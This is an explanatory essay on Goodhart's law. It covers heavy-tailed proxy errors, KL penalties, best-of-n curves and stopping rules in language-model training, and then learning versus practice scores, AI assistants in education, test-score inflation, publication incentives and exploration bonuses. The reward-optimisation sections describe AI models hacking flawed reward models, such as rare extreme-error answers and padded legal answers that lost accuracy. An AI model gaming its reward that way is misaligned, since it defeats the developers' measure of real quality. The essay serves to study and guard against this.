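Normal noise is light-tailed, so extreme errors quickly become very rare. Fewer than 1% of the errors above four standard deviations are also above five. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that a very high score needs a lot of quality, a lot of luck, or some of each. With light tails, some of each is the most likely explanation, so choosing high scores still finds quality. If the noise is heavy-tailed, a huge error isn't much rarer than a large one, and a very high score probably comes from a huge error on an ordinary option.

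You can't tell which case applies from the correlation across all options. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each score is the quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.075. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.97, whatever the distribution of the errors. The table shows the average quality of the kept options under three error distributions. In the power-law column, the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to x^(−2.5).

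| Options kept | Normal noise | Exponential noise | Power-law noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Top 1% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With exponential noise, raising the cut beyond 1, the highest possible quality, doesn't improve the average quality of the options that pass. Every option then needs positive noise to pass, and raising the cut further reduces every option's chance of passing by the same proportion.

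Selection works less well when the noise follows a power law. With a cutoff of 10, an option of quality 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and an option of quality 0 needs at least 10. These are almost equally likely, so selection hardly favours the better option. Errors that pass a given size also exceed it, on average, by an amount proportional to that size, so the good options that pass score 16 on average and the bad ones 16.7. Among the options kept, a higher score is therefore a slight sign of lower quality.

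El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove general versions of these results in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options falls to about zero, making more optimisation useless, and strong when it becomes negative, making more optimisation harmful. For normal noise the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal has a heavier tail than the noise, the correlation among the top options goes to 1, because the highest scores then belong to options that are exceptional. A field in which a few discoveries matter far more than the rest might be like this, as long as the errors in judging them are less extreme.

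These theorems assume that the errors are independent of the goal. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* doubts this for research plans, since ambitious plans probably matter more and are also harder to judge. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For normal distributions and a high cut m, they find

average goal among the options kept ≈ m × (var(G) + cov) / (var(G) + var(noise) + 2 × cov)

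where cov is the covariance of the goal and the noise. They call this case benign, because the goal keeps rising while the correlation goes to zero. Their result assumes that the goal varies more than the noise, which guarantees that the top of the fraction is positive. The funder's example has equal variances and so doesn't meet that condition, but its noise is independent, so the covariance is zero and the goal rises anyway.

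Raising the cut can lower the goal if the noise varies more than the goal and the weakest groups exaggerate most. If the goal has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, raising the cut by one unit lowers the average goal by a quarter of a unit. But in that case the count was a bad guide from the start, and rechecking groups from across the whole field would reveal this.

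Dependence between the errors and the goal is more dangerous when the errors are heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which worse options tend to get larger errors, and optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. Checking only the average and spread of the errors would not reveal the problem.

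The two papers use "strong" differently. In the power-law column above, quality falls back towards the average but no further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this "strong", while Majka and El-Mhamdi call it "weak" and reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum.

### Why a penalty for drifting may not help

Developers who train a language model to raise a reward often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and P(x) is the probability that the new one does, then

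KL = sum over x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The unit of divergence is the nat. For example, choosing at random from the top 1% of the original model's answers gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty offers no guarantee when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. Suppose the reward error on the original model's answers exceeds t with probability 1/t². A new model could answer exactly as before, except that one in 100,000 of its answers has an error above a million. That raises the average reward by at least ten units, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats, without improving any of the other answers.

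If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty instead raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found scores that looked roughly normal in most of their samples. They also searched for text that would get unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of answers would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026. So these two models probably weren't open to this kind of failure, although their errors may well depend on quality. The theorem also shows only that such bad policies exist, and training might not find them.

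### What the measured curves look like

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Its divergence has an exact formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive it by ranking each possible answer from 0 to 1 by its reward and calling the rank u. The original model is equally likely to produce any rank, while the best of n answers has rank u with density n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n distribution, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The best of ten answers is 1.4 nats from the original model, the best of 1,000 is 5.9 nats away, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers.

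In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that the true score under best-of-n followed a simple curve. With d for the square root of the divergence,

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. They chose this formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

The formula implies that optimising cautiously loses little. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and going half that distance achieves three quarters of the peak gain. If the peak is at 6 nats, which requires picking the best of about 1,100 answers, then picking the best of 11 achieves three quarters of the gain. Going twice as far as the peak removes the gain entirely.

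Reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to raise the reward, followed a different curve and diverged much further for the same gain, so a limit in nats set for one method doesn't apply to another. OpenAI reported that with reinforcement learning, on tasks such as summarising, the true score typically began to fall at around 10 nats. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising divergence only had the effect of stopping sooner. The true score at any given divergence was about the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

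Performance on the real goal often rises and then falls as the proxy is optimised harder, but not always. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents this pattern as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the same theory also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery, depending on the conditions. For example, if a reward model scores every answer too high by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and best-of-n can do no harm. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-n as the number of answers grew, but kept rising with more pessimistic scoring.

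The limit also depends on how much data went into the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a proxy that someone has trained on C comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the gain in the true reward can be at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pC)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the divergence allowed, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The comparisons say something about at most 2C answers, of which a fraction p are relevant, and the best of k normal draws is only about √(2 ln k) standard deviations above average. Once K passes the second term in the brackets, more optimisation can't raise the bound.

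To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model as the true judge and trained smaller ones on C of its comparisons, with C ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest true score that best-of-n reached rose in line with the square root of ln C, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. For that proxy, ln C itself fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to C or its square root fitted much worse. The divergence limit should therefore grow with ln C. With best-of-n, a team with twice as many comparisons can roughly double n.

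### Stopping before the goal can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward during training. It describes an agent's policy by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The average reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true reward each have a direction in the space of policies, with an angle θ between them.

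At first the agent can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as the angle θ between the two is less than 90°. But the environment limits which frequencies are possible, so the agent eventually reaches a boundary and has to move along it. If its path is now at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its full rate. The true reward's direction could be another θ further away, so the true reward might start to fall once φ + θ is more than 90°, which is when cos φ is less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its full rate. If θ is at most 30°, that means stopping when the gain drops below half the full rate.

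Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments such as grids and random networks of states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would fall. That is a large loss when about four in five experiments would have had no fall anyway, though it could be acceptable if a fall would be disastrous.

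The guarantee holds only if the upper limit on θ is correct. If the true angle is larger, the agent may do as badly as it would have done without the rule. Someone who can occasionally measure the true reward, for instance by asking experts, can estimate the angle. In a large environment, working out how often a policy takes each action also requires a lot of computation.

### When optimising fully is worse than not optimising

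Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more pessimistic result about an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy for what its designer wants. Under their assumptions, the agent does worse than a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about those wishes.

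The amount of information the proxy needs depends on how much worse an arbitrary outcome would be than an acceptable one, and on how likely it is that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Suppose acceptable performance starts at 0.5, maximising an arbitrary objective would achieve about 0.01, and even the most attainable outcome is possible in only one environment in a million. The proxy would then need at least 2.3 million bits, because the designer has to rank a huge number of outcomes without knowing which will be possible.

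This does not contradict the tail theorems, in which independent errors never make the chosen option worse than a random one, because the baseline here is different. Marklund and colleagues assume that an agent with no knowledge will mostly leave the world as it is, and that the current world is much better than a random possible outcome. For example, a robot that acts at random falls over and changes little, while a very capable robot that pursues a nearly random objective may rearrange everything around it.

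Their main theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. This is unrealistic, because it means that learning one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. They extend the proof to groups of outcomes with identical values, but the requirement is smaller if a capable agent can reach some group more easily than any single outcome. How far the result applies to real systems therefore depends on how well a proxy generalises.

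Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, that limited optimisation can do better than none. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and degree of optimisation will beat the best uninformed policy, as long as the policies that look equally good beforehand actually differ in value. The result doesn't provide a way to find that combination, and it doesn't guarantee that mild optimisation of a badly chosen proxy is safe.

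*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation on principle. The argument is strongest where going too far is irreversible. A laboratory screening compounds, by contrast, can go past the peak, notice that the results are getting worse, and return to an earlier shortlist.

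### Rules for stopping

A simple cap on selection can be set using only the correlation ρ between proxy and goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be harmful. This limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These limits are too strict for most purposes. For the funder's correlation of 0.71, the formula gives 100%, so the funder could not make any selection. Yet choosing the top 1% raises the goal by 1.9 standard deviations. Even in the power-law example, the formula gives 26%, while quality peaks at around the top 6%. The cap is most useful as a warning to people who suspect heavy-tailed errors and cannot check their results.

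Quantilisation means choosing at random from the top fraction f of the options. It multiplies the average harm from unforeseen errors by at most 1/f, compared with choosing at random from all the options. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/f. If scores are normally distributed, a random choice from the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 draws averages 2.51, so quantilisation scores slightly higher for the same limit on harm.

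For the laboratory with 100 compounds, picking at random from the top ten instead of taking the winner lowers the expected true effect from about 1.8 to 1.2, if the noise is normally distributed. In return, the laboratory depends less on any single measurement, and it can check a few random picks to estimate how good the whole shortlist is. But quantilisation can still fail when the fraction is very small. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the noise is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected goal value of a random pick from above a cutoff returns to the average for all options as the cutoff rises.

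A softer version gives every candidate a chance of being chosen that rises with its score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by eight or nine percentage points, but choosing too evenly lost most of the gain. No setting was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of error.

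The most informative rule is to track a second measure that isn't being optimised. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to satisfy lists of criteria, as judged by a cheap model. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600.

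A judge that is always too harsh would lower its whole curve, but it wouldn't make that curve turn down while the other judge's curve rises. The downturn is therefore better evidence than the gap between the judges, although the stronger judge's errors could also change as the answers change.

Yang and colleagues proposed randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't rely on satisfying any one of them. On science questions, this raised the average score in the last third of training from 50.4% to 57.4%. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a higher score than either average. But the peak is the best of about 30 noisy checks, so the team would need a held-out test to estimate the chosen model's real score.

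Some developers track the correlation between the proxy and the second measure instead of the second measure's level. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model to answer yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because the answers grew so long that they hit the length limit before reaching a yes or no. The correlation between the reward and correct answers stayed near zero for much of the training and ended at −0.02, so a developer could have used it to tell that the reward was bad, but not when to stop.

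The decision to stop optimising the proxy should depend on the average of the second measure. The correlation can't generally settle when to stop, because it also goes to zero in the benign case, where the goal is still rising. It does help in deciding whether the proxy can still rank the remaining options.

Some of these questions take more checks to answer than others. In the funder's example, if rechecking reveals a group's true quality, checking about ten groups is enough to show that the top 1% are far better than average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the further gain from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, the funder needs to check about 35 groups from each. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.30 from zero with the same reliability takes about 85 groups. A funder who can make only 20 or 30 checks can still find out whether the chosen groups are good, but should use something other than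 the count to pick among them.

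## Check whether people have learnt

When the learner is a person, the usual proxy is how well they do while they practise. Psychologists call this performance, and they include tests taken straight after practice. Learning is the lasting change in knowledge or skill. It shows in retention, which is what the learner can still do after a delay, and in transfer, which is what they can do in a new situation. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which performance did not track learning, and sometimes one improved while the other got worse.

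### How practice scores mislead

Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, taught students to find the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group did four problems on one solid before starting the next, while the other did the problems in mixed order. Everyone took a test a week later.

| Order of practice | Correct during practice | Correct a week later |
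|---|---|---|
| One kind at a time | 89% | 20% |
| Mixed | 60% | 63% |

A teacher who saw only the practice session would have picked the wrong method. Students who did one kind of problem at a time could reuse the formula from the previous problem. The mixed group had to decide which formula applied, as the test also required. Mixing also spreads each kind of problem over a longer time, which itself helps memory, and Soderstrom and Bjork leave open how much of the benefit comes from this spacing.

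The effect also appears in schools. Rohrer, Dedrick and Burgess ran a randomised experiment with 140 seventh-grade students, published as *The Benefit of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2014). On a later test, the students solved 72% of the problems they had practised in mixed order and 38% of those practised in blocks, according to The Learning Scientists' summary, *Interleaving* (2021).

One explanation is that practice scores depend on how easily somebody can recall something now, while lasting learning depends on how firmly it is connected to the rest of what they know. In this theory, practising something that is already easy to recall does little to strengthen those connections, so methods that let the learner forget a little between attempts lower the practice score but improve retention.

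Practice scores can also hide learning. In an experiment from 1930, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that never found food there kept making many errors. A second group, which found no food until day 11, did just as badly up to then but almost immediately caught up with rats that had found food from the start. The second group had already learnt the maze but had no reason to show it before there was food.

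Learners misjudge their own progress much as teachers do. Kornell and Bjork showed people paintings by several artists, either one artist at a time or mixed together, and then asked who had painted some new pictures. People did better on the artists whose paintings had been mixed together. Yet when asked just after the test which order had helped more, a large majority chose one artist at a time. In a survey of undergraduates, 93% wrongly rated cramming above spaced study. British postal workers who learnt to type postcodes in short, spread-out sessions retained the skill better than colleagues who practised for several hours a day, but they were less satisfied with their training because they felt, correctly, that they were falling behind during it.

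This doesn't make a low practice score a good sign. Soderstrom and Bjork warn that difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it, and a student who can't recall anything gains little from trying.

### Practising with an AI assistant

An assistant that supplies answers can raise practice scores much more than changing the order of the problems can. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two AI assistants with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or computers. Some classes practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4. Others used a tutor built on the same model. The tutor was given the correct solution and common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. The rest had only their books. The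 scores below come from adding each assistant's estimated effect to the average score of the students without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-4 tutor with safeguards | 65% | 32% |

Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its safeguards prevented the harm to exam scores, but it didn't detectably improve them.

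GPT-4 answered only about half of the practice problems correctly, so it might have taught the students mistakes. To check this, Bastani and colleagues compared problems where GPT-4 often made errors of logic with the other problems. These errors lowered practice scores a lot, but the harm on the matching exam problems was about the same as elsewhere. They think the main cause was that students used the assistant as a crutch. The most common message to the ordinary version was "What is the answer?" Practice also counted towards the students' grades, which gave them a reason to ask for answers. The students who had used ordinary GPT-4 didn't believe they had learnt less.

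In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial with 52 people who already knew how to program. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But all 26 of its members completed both tasks, while four of the other 26 ran out of time, so a manager who counted completed tasks would have preferred the group that learnt less.

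The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The typical developer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the first group learnt by fixing those errors.

Scores also varied widely with how people used the assistant. Seven developers who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Four who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39%. Another four, who kept asking it to check and repair their code, averaged 24% and took the longest. Even the 65% average was no better than that of the group without AI, so asking conceptual questions was associated only with avoiding a loss. The developers also chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions might have learnt more anyway.

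The trial was small, and because the quiz came straight after the tasks, it doesn't show what anyone remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin also told the developers to work as fast as they could, and none of the developers needed Trio for their jobs.

Other trials have tested people later, with conflicting results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT scored 89% on a programming task, against 69% for students without it. On a quiz about the content, they scored 41% against 53% immediately afterwards, and 39% against 52% two days later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Barcaui in which students with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days. It also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant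 raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gain was concentrated among participants who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gain when they no longer had access to it.

Some of the harm may come from people giving up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) randomly gave some of 354 people an assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it. On the problems that followed, those who had used the assistant did worse and were less persistent than those who had always worked alone. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after the assistant was removed, and a small gain among less-educated participants. However, it tested participants immediately and didn't set a new task that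 needed the same skills.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed this research in November 2026 in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. They judged that 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection could support conclusions about cause and effect. AI looked more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when it produced their work, but neither use helped consistently. Students often enjoyed learning with AI without learning more. Few studies followed students for longer than about a week, and most of the new studies took place in universities.

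The review also includes an American trial in which students who immediately received the correct answer with an explanation did better than students whose chatbots gave hints first. This suggests that a good assistant should not always withhold answers. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) writes that earlier research had convinced him that AI without guardrails was harmful, but that reading more than 75 studies gave him some cause for optimism.

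Much of the evidence comes from short experiments, but one study covers years of ordinary use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used data from a mathematics platform before and after ChatGPT appeared. As Walker and colleagues describe it, students began to spend less time on problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. Their results on the easy-to-paste problems also fell relative to the graph problems on supervised tests. Nobody assigned students to use AI, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a trial, but a general decline in effort would not explain the difference between the two kinds of problem.

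An assisted score may also be a poor way to compare learners. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 97 people played a board game with an AI's help and then without it. Those who did better with help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31).

### Learning goals and outcome goals

A target can make people learn less even when no assistant is involved. An outcome goal sets a result to reach, such as a number of sales, while a learning goal sets something to find out, such as a number of ways to do the task. Gerard Seijts and Gary Latham, who study management, compared the two in several experiments.

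*The effect of distal learning, outcome, and proximal goals on a moderately complex task* (2001) reports an experiment in which 96 participants drew up class timetables, which they first had to learn how to do. Those with a specific, difficult outcome goal did worse than those told simply to do their best. A difficult learning goal, to discover a set number of ways to do the task well, produced better results than the outcome goal. In a later experiment by the same researchers and two colleagues, participants ran a simulated mobile-phone company. Those with a learning goal reached almost twice the market share of those whose goal was market share itself.

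Somebody who doesn't yet know how to do a task has to try things that may fail. Each failure makes a demanding outcome goal harder to reach, so learners tend to stay with the first method that partly works. Once they know a good method, more searching wastes time, and an outcome goal helps by increasing effort and persistence. Winters and Latham had found this pattern in 1996, also with a timetable task. Outcome goals worked well on a simple version of the task, and learning goals worked well on a complex one.

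Seijts and Latham therefore recommend setting learning goals first and outcome goals once people have the skill. This is the same order as Steinhardt's de-risking and execution. There is less evidence about giving people both at once. A study in the Stanford review came close to testing this by combining an AI tutor with a required standard. American middle-school students who used the tutor learnt significantly more of the practised material only if they also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Overall, the study found no significant improvement on a delayed test.

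A learning goal is still a number that people can game. Participants in a short experiment have little reason to pad a list of strategies, but employees whose bonus depends on its length do.

### Test scores with rewards attached

Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but not once high scores became the goal of teaching. He described a programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their students' test scores improved. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test.

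Ordinary coaching can have a similar effect without cheating, because a test covers only a sample of its subject. If teachers spend more time on the topics and question formats that usually come up, scores rise more than knowledge of the whole subject. Researchers measure the difference by comparing scores on the rewarded test with scores on another test of the same subject that has no rewards.

Kentucky provided such a comparison in the 1990s, when it rewarded or penalised schools according to their scores on a new state test. Koretz and Barron report the results in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average student above 77% of the earlier group. On the National Assessment of Educational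 Progress, a federal test with no consequences for schools, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores didn't rise. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but several times as much on the state test.

The mathematics results suggest that students had learnt something, but that the state test greatly exaggerated how much. Some of the gap could be legitimate, if the state test covered things that Kentucky wanted taught and the federal test left out. That is unlikely to explain the whole reading gain, since better readers should do at least slightly better on any reasonable reading test.

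### Publication counts

Scientists are also rewarded for the number of papers they publish, and this can distort research even if no scientist responds to the reward. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models a population of laboratories in which nobody cheats or plans anything. The laboratories differ in how much effort they put into avoiding errors, and more effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. In each round, an old laboratory closes and a new one copies the methods of a laboratory with many publications, with small random changes.

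If W is a study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, and e is the laboratory's effort, the chance of a false positive when there is no effect is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

and the chance that the laboratory completes a study in a given round is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e). The table uses the model's standard values, with a power of 80% and one tested hypothesis in ten true, and assumes that only positive results get published.

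| Effort | False positive rate | Publications per 100 rounds | Share of publications that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 10 | 27% | 26 | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one, so its methods spread. It also publishes more true findings, about eight per 100 rounds compared with five, because it runs more studies with the same statistical power. But those eight are mixed with 60 false ones, and a reader can't tell which are which. When Smaldino and McElreath added replication studies and a heavy penalty for laboratories whose findings failed to replicate, effort still declined, but more slowly.

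As evidence, they collected reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it had not improved over that period, although methodologists had complained about it throughout. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that selection was the cause, because researchers may have lacked the money for larger samples.

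The model's pessimistic result also depends on what laboratories can change. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2021) let them spend effort on theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Careful methods can then survive even without replication, because a laboratory that tests better hypotheses gets more positive results honestly and so gains less from carelessness.

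Evidence from real funding systems is disputed. Linda Butler argued in 2003 that Australian researchers published more, but with less impact, after their universities' funding began to depend on publication counts. In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (2017), Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström repeated the analysis with data from a longer period and concluded that impact had risen. Both studies measured impact by citations, which are also a proxy, so neither shows whether the findings were correct more often.

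Research on AI in education may have a version of the same problem. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 studies that pool earlier research on the subject. All 39 had positive findings, and the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. Walker and colleagues selected trials based on how they were designed, and those trials had much more mixed results.

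### Tests that show what people have learnt

**It is better to wait before testing.** In one experiment in Soderstrom and Bjork's review, people who had repeatedly studied a list of words recalled 50% of it after five minutes, against 28% for people who had repeatedly tested themselves. After two days, the self-testers were slightly ahead, with 25% against 23%. Ideally the delay should match how long people will need to remember the material. A surprise test is better than an announced one, which mostly measures what people revised the night before.

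Even an immediate test can show that AI assistance reduced learning, as it did in the programming studies, provided that people take the test without AI. Asking them not to use it isn't enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The main trial recorded participants' screens.

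Before choosing the test, a teacher or manager should decide what learners will later have to do alone. If they will have AI at work and never need the skill without it, the assisted score is the one that matters, and the work counts as output. But people who have to notice when the assistant is wrong need some of the skill themselves.

**A good test uses new problems.** In Bastani and colleagues' trial, each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so the exam could show whether students had learnt a method but not whether they could adapt it. Testing people on new problems can also reveal benefits that a narrower test would miss. Children who had practised throwing beanbags from two and four feet later threw more accurately from three feet than children who had practised only at three feet. A good test therefore includes problems that apply familiar methods in unfamiliar settings,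 and some where the learner has to choose the method.

A school can use one test for grades or bonuses and another to find out what students know. The second should have no consequences for teachers, and its questions should change each time. If only a random sample of students take it, and each answers only some of the questions, it can cover more of the subject and is harder to coach for. But some students won't try on a test with no stakes, just as Tolman and Honzik's rats didn't until there was food. The school could offer students a small reward for taking the test seriously, as long as nobody's pay or reputation depends on the scores.

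A school that compares two groups of 30 students has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly the size of the gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial. It would need more than 200 students in each group to detect a gain as small as the one Contractor and Reyes found, and even more if it assigned whole classes instead of individual students. Small pilots can therefore detect serious harm, but they can't show that a new method makes no difference.

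## Choose what to reward in an agent whose job is to explore

A school can test its students a month later to find out what they have learnt. But a program that explores an unfamiliar environment usually gets a reward at every step, so its designer has to decide in advance what counts as learning.

Designers reward exploration because the reward they care about is often too rare for an agent to learn from. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put an agent in the first room of a simulated nine-room maze and rewarded it only for reaching the last room. It never got there in any trial. In most trials, it learnt to reach the last room every time when they also rewarded it for seeing things it had failed to predict.

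An agent like this maximises a sum:

total reward = task reward + β × exploration bonus

where β sets how much the bonus counts. The bonus can work even without a task reward. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari video games without giving them the score. The better of two versions still outscored random play in 75% of the games. This may be because people design games so that players who look for novelty also score points. In Breakout, for example, running out of lives brings back the original wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times, so an agent that seeks surprises tries to stay alive.

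The goal is knowledge of the environment that the agent or somebody else can use later, and the bonus is a proxy for it.

### Two coins

An agent may fail to predict an observation because it doesn't yet know how the world works, or because the world is random. More data can remove the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but not the second, called aleatoric. Many exploration bonuses go wrong by rewarding both.

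Suppose an agent can toss either of two coins. It knows that coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. Entropy measures how unpredictable each toss is. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H = −(sum over x of p(x) × log₂ p(x))

The first toss of either coin has one bit of entropy, because the agent considers heads and tails equally likely. But the agent learns nothing from tossing A. If it knew which way B leans, a toss of B would still have 0.47 bits of entropy, since a 90% coin sometimes lands the other way. The remaining 0.53 bits come from not knowing which way B leans, and this is how much the agent learns on average from the first toss of B.

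Suppose B lands heads. The agent becomes 90% sure that B favours heads, so it expects heads on the next toss with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The entropy of that toss is 0.68 bits, while a toss of A still has one bit, the most that any coin can have. An agent that seeks entropy will therefore switch to A. Tosses of A don't change its beliefs about B, so it will keep tossing A for ever. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because no sequence of tosses has more entropy than tossing A every time.

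### Five things to reward

The simplest bonus depends on visit counts. If the agent has been in situation s on N(s) occasions, the bonus might be

1 / √N(s)

This is a proxy for unfamiliarity, and it makes the agent spread out. But it rewards the agent for visiting a new place even if there is nothing to learn there. An agent with this bonus would toss A and B equally often and waste half of its tosses. The bonus also depends on which situations the designer treats as the same. A screen of 200 black or white pixels can show 2²⁰⁰ different pictures. If the pixels are random and the agent counts pictures, it will practically never see the same one twice, so the bonus will never fall.

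A bonus for prediction error requires a model that predicts the next observation:

bonus = distance between the prediction and the observation

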